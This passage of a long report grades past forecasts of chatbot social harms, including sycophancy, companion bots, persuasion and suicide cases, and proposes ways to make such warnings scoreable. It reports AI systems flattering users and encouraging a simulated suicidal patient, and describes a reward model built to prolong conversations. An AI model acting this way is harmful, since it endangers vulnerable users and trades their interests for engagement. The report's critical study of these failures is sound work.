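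There is better evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can relieve depression. In a 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built for therapy, users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff watched for signs of suicide risk and could step in, which an ordinary ChatGPT user can't count on. The trial was far too small to detect an effect on deaths.

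Chatbots may or may not prevent more suicides than they contribute to. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of a crisis response and checking how many later contact a helpline or a friend. Even if the overall effect were good, a company would still be responsible for failures it could have prevented.

### What alignment researchers had written

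None of the eight main warnings appears to forecast a chatbot that fails to help a suicidal person or encourages the suicide. Yudkowsky's essay on superstimuli comes closest to describing such deaths, since it opens with people who died after playing online games for days without rest. Cotra and Barnes warned of models that please people against their interests, which is closest to the cause. None of them suggested that the first victims might be teenagers in distress. Someone on LessWrong may have raised the danger, but not prominently.

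Safety teams at the labs did know about part of this risk. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 listed encouragement of self-harm among the harmful content an early version could produce, and the company had been training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. But the teams treated self-harm mainly as a problem with single answers, alongside hate speech and advice on weapons. That approach could catch a dangerous question from a stranger but was much less suited to protecting a boy who had been confiding in the chatbot for months.

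### Warnings from people who watched users

The oldest warning from outside the alignment community came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s he built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew how it worked, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with such a program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

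The delusion he meant was people's belief that the program understood them, not psychosis. He was more alarmed that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy with programs like his. He argued that computers shouldn't do such work even if they became able to, because it requires one person to understand another.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist who taught with Weizenbaum at MIT, spent decades watching children and old people with computers, toys and robots. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes a 72-year-old woman, hurt by a break with her son, who comforted a robot seal because she thought it was sad too. Turkle found that people become attached to machines that seem to need them. She feared they would come to prefer the company of machines because they would have to give so little in return.

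In 2021, two papers from AI ethics applied similar concerns to language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people can't help reading meaning and intention into fluent text, even when there is none behind it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, including that people who think of a chatbot as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. The alignment researchers Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so under the rule set out at the start, this report credits both fields for it.

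In a 2023 editorial, the psychiatrist Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Chatbots seem so human that users feel they are talking to a person while knowing they aren't, and he thought this contradiction might contribute to the delusions. His examples included a patient's belief that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

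All five came close to describing the eventual harm. Other researchers had tested for it directly. In 2016, Adam Miner and colleagues told the voice assistants on 68 phones that they were suicidal, were depressed or had been raped, and found the answers inconsistent and often inadequate. In 2020, the French health company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a simulated patient asked whether to kill themselves, GPT-3 answered that they should. Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready for such work.

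### Why the two groups saw different things

Weizenbaum and Turkle began by asking what a machine does to its users, while alignment researchers mostly began by asking what a training process would produce if it kept improving, so the two groups expected trouble at different times. People confided in ELIZA even though it couldn't learn anything, so Weizenbaum had no reason to think the danger would begin only with powerful AI. To someone worried about superhuman systems, a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager a bad answer looks like an ordinary defect that better models will fix.

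That view was partly right, since newer models handle these conversations better. But hundreds of millions of people used the defective ones first. Clinicians were more likely to think of this, because they know that any large group includes some people who are suicidal.

Priorities mattered too, because alignment researchers were choosing among problems they thought might end civilisation. Harm to a small share of users would have ranked low even if they had foreseen it. Barnes already knew that some Replika users felt guilty about leaving, but she used them to show how companion bots might sway opinions. A psychologist would probably have asked how the users were coping.

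The observers' account was also incomplete, because it could explain why people trust a chatbot but not why the chatbot would agree with them. ELIZA mostly asked questions rather than agreeing. Nothing in Weizenbaum's or Turkle's work explains why GPT-4o became more flattering in a single week of April 2025, but the optimisation argument explains it fairly well.

Chai shows why both accounts are needed. In March 2023, the month of the Belgian report, the company's researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They had trained a reward model to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking, and it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. This is very close to what Barnes had warned against, and it worked with a small model that had little skill at planning or persuasion. Nobody has shown that the Belgian man's chatbot used this method. But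 a lonely or frightened person is probably easier to keep talking than most, so a system like this could prolong conversations with the people Turkle worried about without having any way to recognise them.

### Scoring the outside warnings

The same caution about selection bias applies to these warnings as to the forum posts. None included a number or a date, so they can be judged only on the mechanism and form they predicted.

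| | Mechanism | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | Partly held up: people do credit chatbots with understanding, but training adds flattery that ELIZA lacked | Partly held up: false beliefs about chatbots are common, but severe harm seems to fall mostly on vulnerable people |
| Turkle | Held up: people bond with machines that appear to need them | Open: nobody has shown a large, lasting withdrawal from other people |
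| Bender and colleagues | Partly held up: users do read intention into fluent text, but that doesn't explain why some models are more harmful than others | No claim about people in crisis |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Partly held up: many of the users harmed had treated the chatbot as a person, but its share of the blame is unsettled | Held up: some people relied on chatbots in unsafe ways |
| Østergaard | Open: no one has tested whether the contradiction he described causes delusions | Held up: patients' delusions do involve chatbots |

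## What the record says about forecasting social harms

Forecasters were better at predicting why chatbots would cause harm than whom they would hurt. The table below combines the scores for all 23 warnings, and a dash means the forecaster made no claim. "Main list" marks warnings that come at least partly from the eight texts listed at the start, and "Added" marks other warnings from alignment researchers and AI companies. Where part of a claim is still open, the table shows the verdict on the rest.

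| Warning | Group | Mechanism | Form | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can persuade anyone (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Main list | Open | Open | Open | – |
| AI that out-persuades experts (Altman) | Added | Partly | Held up | Held up | Held up |
| Persuasion tools (Kokotajlo, 2020) | Main list | Partly | Open | Open | – |
| AI propaganda by 2026 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Added | Open | Partly | Failed | Failed |
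| Training on approval (Cotra) | Main list | Partly | Partly | Open | – |
| Training on customer feedback (Barnes) | Main list | Partly | Held up | – | – |
| A war of ideas that drives people mad (Wei Dai) | Main list | Open | Open | Open | – |
| People convinced of weird things (commenter, 2023) | Added | Partly | Held up | Partly | Held up |
| Chatbots that play along with wild theories (Yudkowsky, 2024) | Added | Partly | Held up | – | Held up |
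| Advice to avoid new models (davidad) | Added | Open | – | Failed | Partly |
| Competing superstimuli (Yudkowsky, 2007) | Main list | Partly | – | – | – |
| Companion chatbots (Barnes) | Main list | Partly | Partly | Failed | Held up |
| Literal wireheading (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Main list | Partly | Open | Open | – |
| Corrupted values (Wei Dai) | Main list | Open | Partly | – | – |
| Newsfeeds that change their users (Russell) | Added | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
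| Manipulation as a means (Bostrom, Carlsmith) | Main list | Partly | Partly | Open | Open |
| Influence-seeking from training (Christiano) | Main list | Open | Open | Open | – |
| Chatbots that plead for themselves (Kokotajlo) | Added | Partly | Held up | – | Held up |
| Delusions about simple programs (Weizenbaum) | Other field | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Machines that seem to need people (Turkle) | Other field | Held up | Open | – | – |
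| Meaning read into fluent text (Bender and colleagues) | Other field | Partly | – | – | – |
| Unsafe reliance on chatbots (Weidinger and colleagues) | Other field | Partly | Held up | – | – |
| Delusions in people prone to psychosis (Østergaard) | Other field | Open | Held up | – | – |

### Causes, victims and dates

The 18 warnings from alignment researchers and AI companies add up as follows.

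| | Held up | Partly | Failed | Open | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Form | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Scale | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Timing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Two-thirds of the 18 warnings were at least partly right about the cause, though none was completely right. Scale was the only question on which more warnings failed than succeeded. The one clear success on scale was Altman's forecast about persuasion, and Altman runs an AI company rather than doing alignment research. None of the warnings singled out people in crisis as likely victims.

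The predicted dates were surprisingly accurate, with five of the seven that have come due holding up. But half the warnings had no date, and some of the successful ones needed little foresight. Yudkowsky wrote about delusions only about six months before reports of them became common. Barnes expected people to be attached to chatbots by 2026, but some users were already attached to Replika in 2021.

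Claims about mechanisms have an advantage in this kind of scoring because they are hard to refute, so a wrong one is more likely to be left unresolved than marked wrong. One good survey can show that far fewer than "nearly all" teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot. But to show that training on approval doesn't cause flattery, researchers would have to retrain several large models without that training and find no difference in how much they flatter.

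The warnings on the main list did worse than the added ones. Four added warnings account for eight of the ten clear successes on form and timing. People may remember these four because they came true. Three of them also date from 2023 or 2024, when forecasters could already see how chatbots behaved.

### Scoring Barnes's probabilities

*Risks from AI persuasion* contains the only explicit probabilities about these harms that anyone can try to score so far. (Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and Kokotajlo's 5% was about how important the problem is.) Barnes gave a 15% chance to "highly competent persuasion" and 30% each to a companion bot and an assistant bot. Each had to become possible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning. Her tests were roughly these:

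- Highly competent persuasion: someone talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and can fake videos. There is about an even chance that they come away trusting it "more than other sources of information" for at least a few days.
- Companion bot: this is the persona described at the start, which bonds with its user and sways their opinions as a partner would. Whoever controls it must also be able to choose which opinions it conveys.
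- Assistant bot: there is about an even chance that a person expects better advice from the assistant than from friends. They also let it "strongly filter what information they receive" and become locked in to that product.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade probability forecasts. It takes the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

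| What counts as achieved | Barnes's Brier score |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.07 |
| One of the two bots | 0.20 |
| Both bots | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.57 |

If both bots count and highly competent persuasion doesn't, her score is (0.15² + 0.7² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%. If only the companion bot counts, her score is 0.20, which is better than 0.25. Whether she beat that baseline may therefore depend on whether the assistant bot counts.

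Even a score of 0.33 wouldn't show that she was badly calibrated. If her probabilities were exactly right, her average score would be about 0.18, but with only three questions, luck could change it a lot. Both bots also need much of the same technology, so they would tend to arrive together. The chance of both arriving would be 9% if they were unrelated and 30% if one never came without the other.

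### Why nobody can settle the result yet

Barnes asked whether each system would be "technologically possible" with about $100 million of work beyond general progress in AI, so a system can meet her test even if nobody has built it. Even if existing companion apps fail the test, a better-funded one might pass.

The evidence on AI companions is suggestive but doesn't match the test. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI such as ChatGPT. A third of those users, or about 9% of adults online, consider the AI a friend. That 9% is well below an even chance, but most of the other 91% never spent months with a persona tailored to them. Neither the survey nor the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows whether an AI friend sways people's opinions as a partner might.

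The assistant bot is harder to judge because the test combines several conditions. Someone might trust ChatGPT over their friends on tax questions, still get their news from the radio, and switch to Claude next week. That person meets the condition about advice but not the ones about filtering and lock-in.

AI probably hasn't achieved highly competent persuasion, since it failed to persuade about half of its opponents in the best experiments. But those experiments used text and lasted minutes, and nobody has run one with a charismatic avatar, faked videos and unlimited time.

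Barnes's forecast also has a condition about strategic planning, which meant general plans carried out over months, as in doing 90% of a chief executive's job. One common measure of AI's ability to work alone is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. This had reached three hours by April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If an assistant bot first became possible in mid-2026 and AI learned to plan over months in early 2027, Barnes's forecast would count as wrong even though the bot existed, because the gap between the two would be too short.

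Expert forecasts don't settle the matter. Todd found that experts had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expects AI that can do at least 90% of the work in mainly non-physical jobs in about 2050, if it comes this century. That would leave plenty of time, but this forecast could be too slow as well.

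Barnes did better with a prediction that had a date but no probability. In her central scenario for 2026, assistants learn from user feedback to give compelling arguments for the user's position and weak versions of the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann found a tilt towards the user's leaning, which fits her prediction, though they counted the arguments on each side and did not check for distortion.

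### Objections to a favourable verdict

Barnes's pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2026 differ widely on how many people use romantic chatbots. Showing a range of possible futures is reasonable, but she gave no probability for any of them, so admirers and critics can each pick a scenario that supports their view of her forecasting.

Vague wording gives graders even more freedom. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with getting 86% of his predictions right. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, checked the list Diamandis cited and scored it at 7% correct.

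The success rate for the alignment warnings also depends on how successes are counted. The 18 warnings make 56 claims across the four questions. The rate is 88% (30 of 34) if partial successes count and open cases are excluded, but 20% (11 of 56) if only clear successes count and all claims are included.

Impressive forecasts are easy to find in hindsight. If 300 people each publish a different guess about how chatbots will go wrong, and each guess independently has a 1% chance of coming true, there is a 95% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99^300). Its author may seem prescient even if nobody had any special insight. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 2023 commenter, whose row is one of the best in the table.

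To judge such warnings fairly, researchers would need to count the ones that failed, but people seldom repeat those. Barnes had the impression that most past alarms about society's ability to reason had been wrong. She thought this was probably true of the fear that social media increases polarisation. She therefore thought warnings like hers should require stronger evidence.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists some of Yudkowsky's poor predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team might build AI beyond human level by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers making the crucial breakthrough in a basement with little computing power, but recent progress has needed enormous amounts of it.

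None of these forecasts is about manipulation, and Garfinkel says he cherry-picked the failures, so the list is as biased as one containing only successes. Still, the forecasts suggest that noticing a danger and estimating when it will arrive are separate skills. Yudkowsky described delusional spirals before most people had heard of them, which is a reason to read his next warning carefully, but not to accept whatever probability he attaches to it.

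A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Kokotajlo expected far more AI propaganda in 2024 than appeared. Some creators avoided deceptive deepfakes because of legal and reputational risks, and public alarm about AI may have increased those risks.

Anyone who argues that a forecast failed because people heeded the warning should be able to point to a decision that the warning changed, or to worse results where people ignored it. Otherwise the argument could excuse any failed forecast. The case of sycophancy offers it little support. Researchers at Anthropic were testing Cotra's hypothesis by 2023, but OpenAI still had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process in April 2025. Warnings could also have made the harm more likely, if models learned bad behaviour from warnings in their training data.

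### How other forecasters have done

People who predict the future of technology also seem to have more trouble with its social effects. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers. The researchers used only the writers' non-fiction, and Karnofsky's figures cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Subtracting his figures for technology from his totals gives these results, without the ambiguous cases:

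| | Right about technology | Right about its economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Total | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on social effects than on technology. Society may be harder to predict, but some of the technology questions may also have been easier, since many of Clarke's correct predictions said only that progress wouldn't be very exciting.

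*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Of these, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The reviewer had the impression that here too the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones.

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The number of predictions in a text also depends on who counts them. When the reviewer then had a language model search the same text, it found two predictions the reviewer had missed, including one that campaigns to reduce vaccine hesitancy would be the first major use of AI trained to change opinions.

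Social forecasts aren't always exaggerated, though. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the true number is much higher. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

AI researchers were much worse at predicting what AI would be able to do. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Company leaders did best of the groups Todd compared, and were only slightly too optimistic.

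Todd didn't score any forecasts of social harm, but his results are relevant to warnings that tied harm to very powerful AI. Such AI may come sooner than most people thought, and some of the harm, such as sycophancy, has already appeared. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which follows the predictions in Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, also reports that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them.

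Luu judges futurists much more harshly than Karnofsky does. Of the well-known futurists whose predictions were clear enough to grade, none got more than about 10% right. They tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and they rarely examined their past mistakes. People with better records usually knew their subject in depth and learned from their errors. Luu chose these better forecasters from memory, so they are not a fair sample.

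The alignment community's record fits this explanation reasonably well. Alignment researchers were mostly right about what training on approval would reward, a subject they knew well, but they overlooked vulnerable users, whom they knew less about.

But a high success rate doesn't necessarily show deep knowledge. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, largely because Caplan makes conservative predictions and bets against people who make bad ones. Someone who predicted every year since 2001 that no chatbot would harm anyone would have been right most of the time.

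### Making the next warnings scoreable

Tetlock and Karger (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that AI debates "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their panel asks 339 experts for such forecasts every month. The median expert expects AI to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults by 2030, about 2.5 times the current level. A survey can check this forecast, but it concerns use rather than harm.

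The figures depend heavily on definitions. The panel's current level is about 6% of adults, while the Elon survey found social or emotional use among 27% of adults online. Both could be right, because the panel counts only daily use. Professionals have trouble with wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected because of how the panel had framed one of its questions.

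A few habits would make warnings about social harm much easier to score:

- Say who will suffer the harm, how many of them, where and by when, and name the survey or records that will settle it.
- Forecast the harm and its cause separately.
- Give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to test them. If someone gives 20 unrelated events a 30% chance each, about six should happen. Ten or more would happen only about 5% of the time if the probabilities were right. *Futurism’s Track Record* also recommends calibration training and wide ranges for dates.
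- Publish the whole list and grade all of it. *AI 2027 Tracker* does this for 53 predictions, including nine that nobody can test yet. The author of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded all ten of that year's predictions in August and marked one as already wrong, because AI had beaten a Pokémon game sooner than expected.
- Say what the forecast assumes about the response. For example, a forecaster could give one probability if companies keep training on user ratings and another if they stop.

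When a forecast includes numbers, readers can also measure how far off it was, which is more informative than marking it right or wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Nobody could do the same for Christiano's essay, because it has no numbers to compare with events.

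The 2023 commenter's warning, that AI only a little more intelligent could get a lot of people addicted or convinced of weird things, shows what a rewrite would involve. A scoreable version of the part about addiction, with invented numbers, might look like this:

There is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2029, a survey of 5,000 randomly chosen American adults will find that at least 2% tried to spend less time talking to chatbots of any kind in the past year, failed, and lost sleep, work or time with other people as a result. If researchers randomly assign 1,000 such people to their usual chatbot or to a version trained without user ratings, there is a 40% chance that at least a fifth fewer people in the group with the new version will still fit this description after six months than in the group with the usual chatbot. This second forecast is void if nobody finishes such a trial by the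 end of 2029.

The survey has to be large because the harm is rare. In a sample of 5,000, 2% is 100 people, and the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. In a sample of 500, 2% is only ten people, too few to distinguish it from 1% with any confidence.

The survey tests the predicted form, scale and timing of the harm, and the trial tests the predicted cause. If the survey found 3% and the trial found no difference between the groups, the forecaster would have been right that many people would struggle to stop, but wrong that training on user ratings was the cause.
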